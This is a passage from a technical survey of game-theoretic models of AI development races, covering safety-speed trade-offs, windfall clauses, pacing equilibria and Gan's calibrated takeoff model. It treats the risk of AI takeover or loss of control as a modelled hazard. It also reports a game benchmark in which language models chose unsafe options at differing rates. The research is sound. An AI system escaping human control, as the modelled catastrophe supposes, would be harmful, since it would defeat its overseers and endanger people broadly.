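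| 0.5 | 0.4 (loses) | 0.4 (loses) | 0.4 (loses) |
| 0.7 | 0.5 (wins) | 0.4 (loses) | 0.4 (loses) |
| 1.3 | 0.5 (wins) | 0.8 (wins) | 1 (wins) |

At a capability of 0.5, the team could win only by cutting its safety to 0.3, and winning that way is worth less to it than losing. So it loses, and all safety levels above 0.3 are equally good. At 0.7, it can win with a safety level of 0.5, which is its only best choice. At 1.3, it wins with full safety. If the team even slightly prefers to be careful when it expects to lose, its safety goes from 1 to 0.5 and back to 1 as its capability rises.

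Single crossing fails between capabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, because safety levels of 0.5 and 0.8 are equally good at the lower capability, but 0.8 is worse at the higher one. Interval dominance fails too. It would exempt this pair only if some level in between were better than 0.8 at the lower capability, and none is. Safety doesn't consistently fall with capability either, since it rises between capabilities of 0.7 and 1.3. Extra chips or engineers could therefore make a trailing team less careful by giving it a chance of winning.

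In the laboratory experiment described above, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. This result fits the middle row of the table better than the top row, but the comparison does not distinguish a team that can still catch up from one that cannot.

The direction is known again when each team knows only its own capability. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A stronger team is more careful because it would probably win anyway and so has more to lose from a disaster.

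### More teams, more information and a shared windfall

In all three formulas, higher enmity raises the risk of disaster unless every team remains fully safe. In *Racing to the precipice*, adding teams also raises the risk if capabilities are unknown or public, with the same exception. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes each one less careful, but it also makes the winner more likely to be a strong team, which takes fewer risks. In that case, with an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent if μ is 1, but lowers it from 3.0 to 1.3 percent if μ is 5 (calculated here from the paper's formulas).

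The effect of information on risk also has no fixed direction, as in the model in Section 6, except that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk in that case is zero.

A higher μ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners and lowers the risk in all three settings. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman think policy can do little about μ, apart from favouring research approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They see more scope for lowering enmity through trust, shared technology and joint projects.

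A windfall clause, under which AI companies commit to donating part of any extremely large profits, lowers enmity by changing the payoffs. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add one to this model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize to causes that the companies value less than their own profits. Let d be the enmity towards these causes, on the same scale as e. The clause has two effects:

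- It multiplies every company's payoff by 1 − τd. This is a rescaling, so it does not affect safety.
- It multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), which is below 1 if d is below 1. This increases safety unless the leader is already fully safe.

If companies donate half of the prize and d is 0.4, an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.31, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.64. If d is 1, companies consider the donations as bad as a disaster, so enmity does not change and the windfall clause has no effect on safety. A windfall clause therefore works because the loser gains from the winner's donations. Taking money from the winner alone would not generally have the same effect.

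The next table shows the direction of each response when the rivals' choices are fixed. "Reversed" means that the condition holds as the parameter falls.

| Payoff | Parameter | Condition met | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race payoff, no separate cost, B > 0 | Prize, W | Single crossing | Speed never falls |
| Race payoff, no separate cost, B = 0 | Prize, W | Single crossing, both ways | Speed does not change |
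| Race payoff, no separate cost, B < 0 | Prize, W | Single crossing, reversed | Speed never rises |
| Race payoff with a separate cost, B ≥ 0 | Prize, W | Single crossing | Speed never falls |
| Race payoff with a separate cost, B < 0 | Prize, W | None in general | Depends on the size of B and the cost |
| Race payoff, with or without a separate cost | Losing stake, B | Increasing differences, reversed | Speed never rises |
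| Race payoff, no separate cost | Danger that grows with speed, h | Single crossing, reversed | Speed never rises |
| Race payoff, no separate cost | Danger from outside | Single crossing, both ways | Speed does not change |
| Race payoff, with or without a separate cost | Severity of a disaster, D | Increasing differences, reversed | Speed never rises |
| *Racing to the precipice* | Enmity, e | Increasing differences, reversed | Safety never rises |
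| *Racing to the precipice*, trailing a known rival | Own capability, c | Neither single crossing nor interval dominance | Safety can fall and then rise |

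## How does a developer respond to a faster rival?

We held the rival's speed y fixed in Section 7 and now treat it as the parameter. A faster rival lowers the developer's chance of winning, p, so the developer has less to lose from a disaster. It can also raise or lower the amount that a little extra speed from the developer adds to p. The developer's response depends on how these two effects compare. We derive the results below ourselves unless we cite a source.

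### When danger is the only cost of speed

Suppose, as in Section 3, that the losing stake B and the separate cost C are both zero. The logarithm of the payoff is then

ln S(x) + ln p(x, y) + ln W.

Only the middle term contains both speeds. Its cross-derivative, the rate at which its slope in x changes as y rises, is 1/(x + y)² in the ratio contest and k²p(1 − p) in the logit contest. Both are positive at every pair of speeds, so the payoff is log-supermodular in the two speeds. Single crossing therefore holds, and a faster rival never leads the developer to slow down. This is true whether the developer is ahead or behind, and for any set of available speeds.

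In the ratio contest with S = 1 − x, for example, a developer that goes from a speed of 0.2 to 0.3 lowers its chance of avoiding a disaster from 80 to 70 percent, a fall of one eighth, whatever the rival does. Against a rival at 0.1, the move raises p from 67 to 75 percent, a rise of one eighth, which is not quite enough to make up for the added danger. Against a rival at 1, it raises p from 17 to 23 percent, a rise of more than a third, so the developer speeds up.

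### When speed has its own cost

The result changes if speed costs money instead of creating danger. The payoff is then p(x, y)W − C(x). The developer pays C(x) whether it wins or loses, so we need the cross-derivative of p itself instead of its logarithm. In the logit contest this is

k²p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

and in the ratio contest it is (x − y)/(x + y)³. Both are positive when the developer is ahead and negative when it is behind, and the sign turns at even odds. A leader speeds up when its rival does, because the race is getting closer. A laggard slows down, because the race is getting further out of reach and each unit of speed costs as much as before.

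In the ratio contest, with a prize of 4 and a cost of 1 per unit of speed, a developer's best speed against a rival at speed y is 2√y − y. This rises until both developers are at speed 1, then falls, reaching zero when the rival's speed is 4. A limit that cut the rival's speed from 4 to 1 would therefore raise the developer's best speed from 0 to 1.

If speed is both costly and dangerous, the turning point lies below even odds. Let h be the proportional fall in S for each unit of speed. In the logit contest, the cross-derivative of the payoff is positive when

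p > 1/2 − h/(2k).

A developer that is slightly behind then also speeds up in response to a faster rival, and if h is at least as large as k, every developer does. The rival's speed reduces how much a disaster would destroy but not the cost of chips.

### When losing is worth something

Now set the separate cost back to zero and let B be positive. The cross-derivative of the log payoff is positive, in both contests, when

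(W − B)p² > B(1 − 2p).

Gan derives this condition for the logit contest, where W − B is the prize and B is the enterprise value. It also holds for the ratio contest, and a little algebra turns it into

p/(1 − p) > √(B/W).

The developer's odds of winning must exceed the square root of the ratio of the losing stake, B, to the prize, W. With W = 9 and B = 1, the odds must exceed 1 to 3, which is a 25 percent chance of winning. A leader always meets the condition if winning is worth more than losing. A developer that is far behind does not, because most of its expected payoff comes from second place, and a disaster would destroy the second-place payoff too, while a faster rival does not reduce it.

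The next table compares three developers in the ratio contest. The first two face the danger S = 1 − x.

| Rival's speed | Best speed, danger only, B = 0 | Best speed, danger only, W = 9 and B = 1 | Best speed, cost only, W = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0 |

In the third column, the best speed peaks when the rival's speed is 1, where the developer's chance of winning is exactly 25 percent. The condition also explains why, in Section 3, a developer with a prize of 9 sped up as its rival's speed rose from 0.4 to 0.8, while a developer with a prize of 3 slowed down. At a prize of 3, the required chance of winning is 37 percent, and that developer's chance was already lower.

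A larger prize makes a developer more likely to speed up in response to a faster rival, and a larger losing stake makes it less likely. If the losing stake B is zero or negative, the condition holds at every chance of winning, provided the average value of the race without a disaster is positive. A state that would prefer a disaster to defeat therefore never slows down because its rival has sped up.

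The condition describes small changes around a given speed. In the ratio contest, single crossing over the whole range of speeds fails whenever B is positive, because a developer near speed 0 has almost no chance of winning. This is why the developer in Section 2 that could choose only speed 0 or 0.75 stopped when its rival sped up.

### More than two labs

If N labs are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and the condition becomes

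(W − B)/B > N(N − 2).

Gan uses this form to ask how labs respond when one of them slows down. With two labs the condition always holds, because the right side is zero. Winning must add more than 3 times the losing stake with three labs, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five. If the condition holds, one lab's restraint leads the others to slow down a little, and if it fails, they speed up. Restraint is therefore less likely to spread when there are more competitors, even if the prize and the losing stake stay the same.

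Gan's calibration has three labs and a prize of exactly 3 times the enterprise value, which puts it on the boundary between speeds reinforcing each other and offsetting each other. A small change in one lab's speed therefore has no effect on the others. A large cut in one lab's research raises each rival's chance of winning above one third, where speeds reinforce each other, and in his simulations the rivals then slow down. By the same formula, a large increase would push each rival's chance below one third, and a rival would also slow down if the third lab's speed did not change.

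### Dangers that depend on both developers

So far the danger has depended only on the developer's own speed. More generally, let the chance of no disaster be e^(−H), where the hazard H may depend on both developers' speeds. The log payoff then contains the term −H(x, y), whose cross-derivative is added to that of ln p.

If each developer creates its own hazard and the total is the sum of the two, no term depends on both speeds, so the rival's hazard does not affect the developer's choice of speed, as with Gan's labs in Section 7.

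If the hazard depends only on the faster developer's speed, a faster rival gives a developer more reason to speed up, because the slower developer can do so without adding any danger until it matches its rival's speed.

The opposite happens if the hazard depends on total speed and grows more than in proportion to it. Each unit of the developer's speed then adds more danger when the rival is fast, which is a reason to slow down. If the hazard grows exactly in proportion to total speed, the effect is neutral again.

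The next table uses the ratio contest with B = 0 and C = 0.

| Rival's speed | Separate hazards, H = (x² + y²)/2 | Faster developer sets the hazard, H = max(x, y)²/2 | Hazard from total speed, H = (x + y)²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.36 |

The three hazards reflect different ideas of what could go wrong. If the danger is that the most capable system escapes human control, the hazard depends on the faster developer's speed. If each lab's system could cause its own disaster, each lab's hazard depends on its own speed. If the danger is that many new systems together overwhelm regulators or the people who defend computer networks, total speed may matter most. An analyst who is unsure which of these is right is also unsure whether a faster rival would make a developer speed up.

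### When the rival responds too

If two developers race and each one's best speed rises with the other's, the race has a lowest and a highest equilibrium, provided that payoffs are continuous and speeds have an upper limit. Starting both developers at the limit and letting each repeatedly choose its best speed against the other's leads to the highest equilibrium. Neither can exceed the limit, so each then faces a rival that is no faster than before and again chooses a speed that is no higher. The speeds eventually settle, and they cannot fall below any equilibrium on the way. Starting from the lowest speeds leads to the lowest equilibrium. If a larger prize raises each developer's best speed against any given rival speed, it raises both equilibria.

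The slowest and fastest equilibria can be far apart. In the middle column of the table above, the developer matches any rival faster than about 0.71, so every common speed from 0.71 upwards is an equilibrium. With a speed limit of 2, both developers could settle at 0.71, with a 78 percent chance of no disaster, or at 2, with a 14 percent chance. Each wins half the time in either case, so both prefer the slower speed. But if both are at 2, a developer that slows down alone gives up its chance of winning without making the race any safer.

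If each developer's best speed falls as its rival's speed rises, this argument does not apply. A larger prize may then speed up one developer and slow the other.

### Racing or pacing

Fudenberg and Koh study slow and fast outcomes in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), using the model from Section 7. Two firms risk a disaster once the more capable one passes a safety threshold. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, where a speed of 0 is a pause and a speed of 1 is a race at full speed. The threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1.

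The hazard depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of the threshold. Before a disaster, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability A′ earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βA′), with α > β > 0.

Log profit in this model has no term that combines the two firms' capabilities, so a more capable rival does not change the percentage by which a firm's own progress raises its profit. Strategic interaction comes instead from the shared hazard and from what each firm expects the other to do next.

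Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while a leader that is not too far above the threshold waits for it. Once the firms are level, they advance together with the threshold.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ and the firms discount at rate r. If they start level on the threshold, each with a profit of 1, racing forever is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β) to each firm and pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Racing is worth more when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).

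The cutoff for λ is higher when a firm's rival always races. Giving up one unit of capability lowers the firm's log profit by α. A racing firm pulls away from the threshold at the rate 1 − g, so being one unit less capable reduces its total exposure to the hazard by at most λ/(1 − g). Racing is therefore the best response if λ is no more than (1 − g)α.

| Hazard, λ | Racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? |
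|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The same table holds if the hazard grows with the distance from the threshold, with λ replaced by the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the equivalent hazard is 0.9. Pacing from the threshold is then worth 0.40 to each firm, and racing is worth 0.345. A firm with a small lead over a rival that will always race gets 0.345 per unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.340 if it waits for the rival to catch up and then races. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if both paced.

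A firm's response to a fast rival thus depends on what the rival would do after catching up. The leader can wait if the rival would then pace, but if the rival would keep racing, waiting only gives up the lead. The leader can't tell which kind of rival it faces from speed alone, because both kinds race while they are behind.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and a lower discount rate all favour pacing. Each can only widen the range of conditions in which pacing is an equilibrium and narrow the range in which racing is. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3, which was too low for pacing to be an equilibrium, is then too high for racing to be one (calculated here). Faster safety progress makes a race less dangerous, but it also lets a pacing firm grow faster, and the second effect is larger. However, if the hazard starts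 at zero and grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

The discount rate affects the two cutoffs only if the hazard increases with the distance from the threshold. A patient firm then gives more weight to the greater dangers it would meet later in a race.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay, because a company's internal models are usually ahead of the ones it has released. During this delay, a firm can race without its rival noticing and build a lead that it keeps afterwards. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the delay. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the delay is short enough. At or above the upper cutoff, it survives any delay. In the constant-hazard example above, the longest tolerable delay is about seven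 times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6 (calculated here). Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

The model has only two firms, and its safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever they do. Pacing would be more attractive than these cutoffs imply if pausing freed researchers for safety work or, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, if the firms cared about the harm a disaster does to others.

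### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a race. They matched online participants in pairs, and 340 people completed the task. In each round, each participant chose between Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The participant who was ahead at the end received a prize of 100, or each received 50 if they tied.

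Participants also earned something in every round.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A winner, or a participant who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback and kept their round earnings.

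Over nine rounds, the average length, two participants who always choose Safe get 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe get 61 on average if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. But mutual safety is hard to sustain, because a participant who chooses Unsafe just once against an otherwise identical rival wins instead of tying.

To see what the payoffs imply about position, suppose participants know the ninth round is the last. The rival has chosen Unsafe in four of the first eight rounds and is equally likely to choose either option in the ninth. The table shows how much a participant gains on average by choosing Unsafe instead of Safe.

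| Position before the last round | Gain, maximum risk 10% | Gain, maximum risk 60% | Gain, maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step behind | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Half a step behind | 25.0 | 18.0 | 13.8 |
| Level | 47.8 | 30.1 | 19.4 |
| Half a step ahead | 23.6 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 step ahead | 0.0 | −7.0 | −11.1 |

In each column, the gain turns negative at most once as the participant's lead grows, so under these payoffs a participant who falls behind should never become more careful. Someone who is certain to lose should choose Unsafe, because only winners can suffer a setback. A higher maximum risk never makes Unsafe more attractive. Raising it from 10 to 60 percent changes the best choice only for a participant who is a full step ahead, and raising it from 60 to 90 percent changes no one's best choice.

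Participants' average response to risk roughly fits this pattern. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned to compare only the two higher levels, where they found no difference, and added the 10 percent group later. The eight-point drop is in the expected direction, but it is not statistically significant in their regressions, which control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

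The evidence on how being ahead or behind affects choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each additional step of lead was associated with 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe when both participants had just chosen Safe, but 23 percent higher odds when both had just chosen Unsafe (calculated here from the paper's estimates). In a simpler regression that does not separate these cases, leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Participants were not assigned to be ahead or behind, and choosing Unsafe puts a participant ahead, so risk-takers are more common among the leaders. This could hide a tendency to become careful when ahead.

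Participants tended to follow their rivals. The odds that a participant switched from Safe to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Part of this link arises because some pairs took more risks throughout. When the regression allows for differences between pairs, the ratio falls to 1.3 and is no longer clearly different from 1. The payoffs in the table of rounds give no direct reason to copy a rival, since Unsafe adds 1.4 whatever the rival does. A rival's Unsafe choice matters because it changes the positions in the race and what a participant expects to happen next.

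### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the rate among seven models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

In a theoretical benchmark reconstructed from the earlier experiment, players choose among four simple strategies and copy the more successful ones. The benchmark predicts Unsafe rates of 99 percent at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 percent and 2 percent at 90 percent. People's Unsafe rates did not collapse in this way. The AI model closest to the predicted pattern was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest.

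The models also reacted to different things. Pham and colleagues measured how much each piece of information helped to predict the next choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the total for people, 51 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 4 percent for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the players mattered most. A large share doesn't prove that a player was reacting to its rival. The rival's last move also appeared important for Claude Opus 5, but both players in its races were responding to the same level of risk, so each one's moves reflected that level.

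In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano responded to its position in the direction that the payoffs imply. It chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time in the lead, 30 percent in the middle and 33 percent in last place. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks, the order reversed, to 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from the same selection effect as among people, in which players that choose Unsafe more often tend to end up ahead. Position made little difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, which chose Unsafe 84 percent of the time in the lead and 87 percent in last place.

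Adding players did not consistently raise or lower the rate of unsafe choices either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16 percent of decisions with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. This comparison does not isolate the effect of more rivals, because the payoffs in each round also change with the number of players.

There is also some doubt about whether language models respond to the payoffs at all. Pham and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Its choices also changed when they replaced the labels Safe and Unsafe with P and Q, although the game was the same. Across the models they tested, changing the executive described in the prompt from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking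 raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. Among people, risk attitudes measured before the race had almost no relation to how often they chose Unsafe.

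## Does the method work on a full model of racing labs?

So far we have mostly changed one parameter at a time while holding the rival's speed fixed. Gan's model combines a prize, a shared danger, impatience and several labs that respond to one another. Gan compares how fast labs develop when they race with how fast they would develop under a common rule, a single research share for every lab that maximizes their combined payoff. In his calibration, the takeoff period lasts 18 months when three labs race and 69 months under the common rule. These durations depend on many assumptions, but the finding that racing labs develop faster depends on only a few.

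### From research share to arrival date

Each lab in the model divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. It picks a research share x, the fraction that goes to capability research, and keeps it throughout the takeoff. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. The reference split is 50 percent for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers, as in Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

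Each lab's compute doubles every six months, whatever share it chooses. Capability runs from 0 to 1 between the two milestones that defined the takeoff in Section 1. The pace of progress grows with the square root of the compute spent on research, and the same compute produces ten times as much progress at the end of the takeoff as at the start. The arrival date T(x), the month in which a lab reaches 1, then satisfies

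2^(T(x)/12) = 1 + 1.83√(0.5/x).

At a research share of 50 percent, T is 18 months. Halving the share delays arrival only to 22.1 months, because the slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

### From arrival date to payoff

The catastrophe in the model is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. At time t, the hazard is

[state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress] × e^(−0.086t).

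State hazard is the monthly danger of using a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model, and it builds up with each gain in capability. The last factor represents safety knowledge, and a year of safety research cuts every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge but spends more months there.

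The cumulative hazard H(x) is the total hazard over the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At a 50 percent research share, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent. In the calibration, three quarters of this hazard falls in the last three months, when capability rises from 0.5 to 1.

With N labs, a lab's payoff is

U(x) = e^(−[H(x) + rivals' H]/N) × e^(−rT(x)) × (Πp + B).

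The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe. Dividing by N keeps the industry's total hazard at a common share the same for any number of labs. The second factor discounts the future at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month. In the third, Π = W − B is the prize, the premium for winning. The chance of winning, p, comes from the logit contest over arrival dates in Section 1:

p = e^(−kT(x)) / [sum of e^(−kT) over all labs], with k = 0.075 per month.

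### Where the numbers come from

Gan says his inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. Four of them come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026. To illustrate a limit on risk, the AI Futures Project assumed three companies, a full-speed takeoff of 18 months and a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation could cut to about 40 percent. It gives these figures "for the sake of example" and stresses that it is uncertain how fast takeoff will be and how hard it will be to make AI safe.

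Gan uses the 40 percent figure to set the rate at which safety research adds knowledge. He interprets it, on his own assumption, as the risk that would remain if a lab paused for 12 months at the start of the takeoff. The 50 percent research share of racing labs is also an input, because Gan sets k at the value that makes 50 percent an equilibrium. The model therefore calculates how much labs would slow down if something about the race changed, but it does not predict how fast they race.

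### Three ways of setting the pace

Gan compares racing with two alternatives. Under a common rule, the labs arrive together, so speed does not affect who wins. Without a contest, each lab still chooses its own research share, but a lottery awards the prize.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe | Cut in H that justifies one more month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
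| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 0.0025 |
| Labs without a contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | 0.0075 |
| Racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 0.083 |

The last column is what Gan calls the hurdle, the amount by which another month of delay must cut H to be worth accepting. Under a common rule, which counts the whole hazard, the hurdle is the discount rate. A lab that chooses alone bears the full loss from delay but counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the hurdle. The contest raises it much further, because a month of delay also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize.

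A research share of 0.06 percent is less of a pause than it looks, because the model assumes that compute keeps growing fast. After 69 months, the lab has about 2,900 times its initial compute, so 0.06 percent of it is more than the entire initial stock (calculated here). If compute grew more slowly because labs had slowed down, the takeoff would take far longer at the same share. Gan lists the fixed growth of compute among the limits of his model.

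### Ranking the speeds

Gan's proof uses what he calls the value of a month,

V(x) = H′(x)/(−T′(x)),

which is the cut in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. If the best share lies below the ceiling, V equals the hurdle there. If V also rises with the research share, a higher hurdle means a higher share, which gives the order in the table.

But in some versions of the model, V peaks and then falls as the research share rises. With a nine-month takeoff, the peak is at a share of 16 percent. If state hazard makes up three quarters of the full-speed hazard instead of half, the peak is at about 68 percent. Gan notes that his general result does not cover the whole range of shares in these cases, so he checks the equilibria numerically.

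The ranking does not need a rising V, as the following argument, worked out here, shows. Take the logarithm of each payoff and drop everything that does not depend on the lab's own share. For the two cases in which labs choose separately, also multiply by N. The best share doesn't change, and it maximizes

- under a common rule, −H(x) − rT(x);
- without a contest, −H(x) − NrT(x);
- in a race, −H(x) − NrT(x) + N ln(Πp + B).

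Going from a common rule to separate choices adds −(N − 1)rT(x) to the payoff, which rises with x because more research means an earlier arrival. Introducing the contest adds N ln(Πp + B), which also rises with x because an earlier arrival improves the chance of winning. Each added term therefore increases the gain from every move to a higher share, so the payoffs have strictly increasing differences, with the case as the parameter. By the result on monotone selection in Section 2, every best share without a contest is at least as high as every best share under a common rule, and every best share in a race is at least as high as every best share in the other two cases.

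In a race, p also depends on the rivals' shares, so we hold them at their equilibrium values. The expression for labs without a contest doesn't contain the rivals' shares, so the argument also covers equilibria in which labs choose different shares. In these equilibria, no lab does less research than it would without the contest.

The probabilities of catastrophe have the same order (also worked out here). Call the best shares x₁ under a common rule, x₂ without a contest and x₃ in a symmetric race. Since x₁ is best under a common rule and x₂ is best without a contest,

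H(x₂) − H(x₁) ≥ r[T(x₁) − T(x₂)],
H(x₃) − H(x₂) ≥ Nr[T(x₂) − T(x₃)].

The right sides cannot be negative, because a higher share never delays arrival. In the calibration, the contest shortens the takeoff by 37 months, so it must raise H by at least 37 × 0.0075, or 0.28. The actual increase is about 1.26. In Section 7, a more dangerous technology slowed the developer but could raise or lower the risk. Here the risk can be ranked because the three cases share the same function H.

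### What the argument leaves open

The best share can be the same in all three cases. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add months of exposure, and all three best shares would be at the ceiling of 95 percent. The ranking of two cases is strict if H, T and p are smooth, more research makes arrival strictly earlier, and the slower case's best share lies between zero and the ceiling. The added term then makes the slope positive at that share, so the faster case's best share must be higher, as in Edlin and Shannon's argument in Section 2.

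Gan's assumption about V still helps to show that there is only one symmetric equilibrium with a share below the ceiling. Without it, several shares could meet the racing condition, and some could be payoff minima. There may also be no symmetric equilibrium. Gan's numerical search found none when he halved the rate at which safety research adds knowledge.

The ranking also depends on each lab keeping a constant share throughout the takeoff, so it does not cover labs that adjust their speed as they watch one another, like the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

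### Adding another lab

Increasing differences are also not enough to compare races with different numbers of labs. A new lab changes both the contest and the shares that the other labs choose, and these changes can offset each other. By the N(N − 2) condition in Section 8, they do so near a tie in Gan's calibration once there are four or more labs. Gan therefore uses the hurdle and assumes that V rises.

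The result depends on how the hazard changes when a lab joins the race. The next table gives the hurdle, measured as a cut in H per month of delay. Gan reports the values for two to four labs in the second column, and the other values follow from his formulas.

| Number of labs | Hurdle, total hazard fixed | Research share, total hazard fixed | Hurdle, hazard fixed per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 11% | 0.075 |
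| 3 | 0.083 | 50% | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.106 | 95% | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 95% | 0.075 |

If the total hazard at a common share is the same for any number of labs, each lab counts a smaller part of its own hazard when a fourth joins, and has another rival to win the prize from. Both effects raise the hurdle, so research never falls. If each lab brings its own hazard, it counts the same part of that hazard however many labs there are. Adding labs then matters only through the contest, whose effect peaks at three labs. Beyond that, each lab's chance of winning gets small, the enterprise value makes up more of its payoff, and research can fall.

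More labs can create more total danger even when each lab does less research. In Gan's calculations, total risk rises with each added lab, from one to five, but he presents this as a numerical result, not a general one. Each new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model split a fixed pool.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

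Gan also asks how much of the 69-point gap in risk between racing and a common rule comes from the contest. Removing the contest alone closes 91 percent of the gap. But if we first make each lab count all the hazard from its own research, labs cut their research share to 3.1 percent and the risk falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

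Increasing differences cannot rank these two partial remedies. Labs that count all of their hazard and still compete have two terms that labs counting only a third of it and facing no contest do not. The term ln(Πp + B) favours speed, and the term (N − 1)rT(x) favours delay. At a full-speed risk of 75 percent, the labs without a contest are slower, with a research share of 0.33 percent against 3.1 percent for the competing labs. At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, which Gan treats as a cautious lower case, they are faster, with 5.2 percent against 3.1 percent. A policymaker would therefore need an estimate of the danger to know which remedy would slow labs more.

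If the full-speed risk falls below about 11.8 percent, the contest is no longer needed to explain fast racing, because labs put more than half of their compute into research even when speed has no effect on who wins. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a probability of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume an 18-month takeoff. The general ranking still holds in this range, but much of the speed comes from impatience and from danger that falls on other labs.

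### One lab slows, or every lab publishes

Gan finds that when one lab adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction if the rule bound every lab. A milder limit achieves a similar fraction. If one lab cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

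Gan proves that an ideal form of open source would slow labs to the common rule's pace. Suppose that every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so that all of them work from the same frontier. Let z be the average of their research shares. Each lab's payoff is then

e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/N).

This is the payoff under the common rule divided by N, so the best z is the best common share. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research changes the hazard and the arrival date for all labs together.

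Gan lists several ways real releases fall short of this ideal. A lab that publishes late has a head start, and private research restores part of the contest. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, who are not in the model. His result therefore concerns the incentive to race among labs that share everything, and it does not show that releasing today's models would slow development.

### Safety gains that racing gives back

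In the log example in Section 5, more safety effort always made an extra unit of speed less dangerous. In Gan's model, more safety effort also makes waiting more useful, because knowledge takes time to build. These effects push the research share in opposite directions, so we cannot tell which way the labs will respond to better safety research without numerical values. In the next table, we vary the rate at which safety research adds knowledge and keep everything else at its baseline value.

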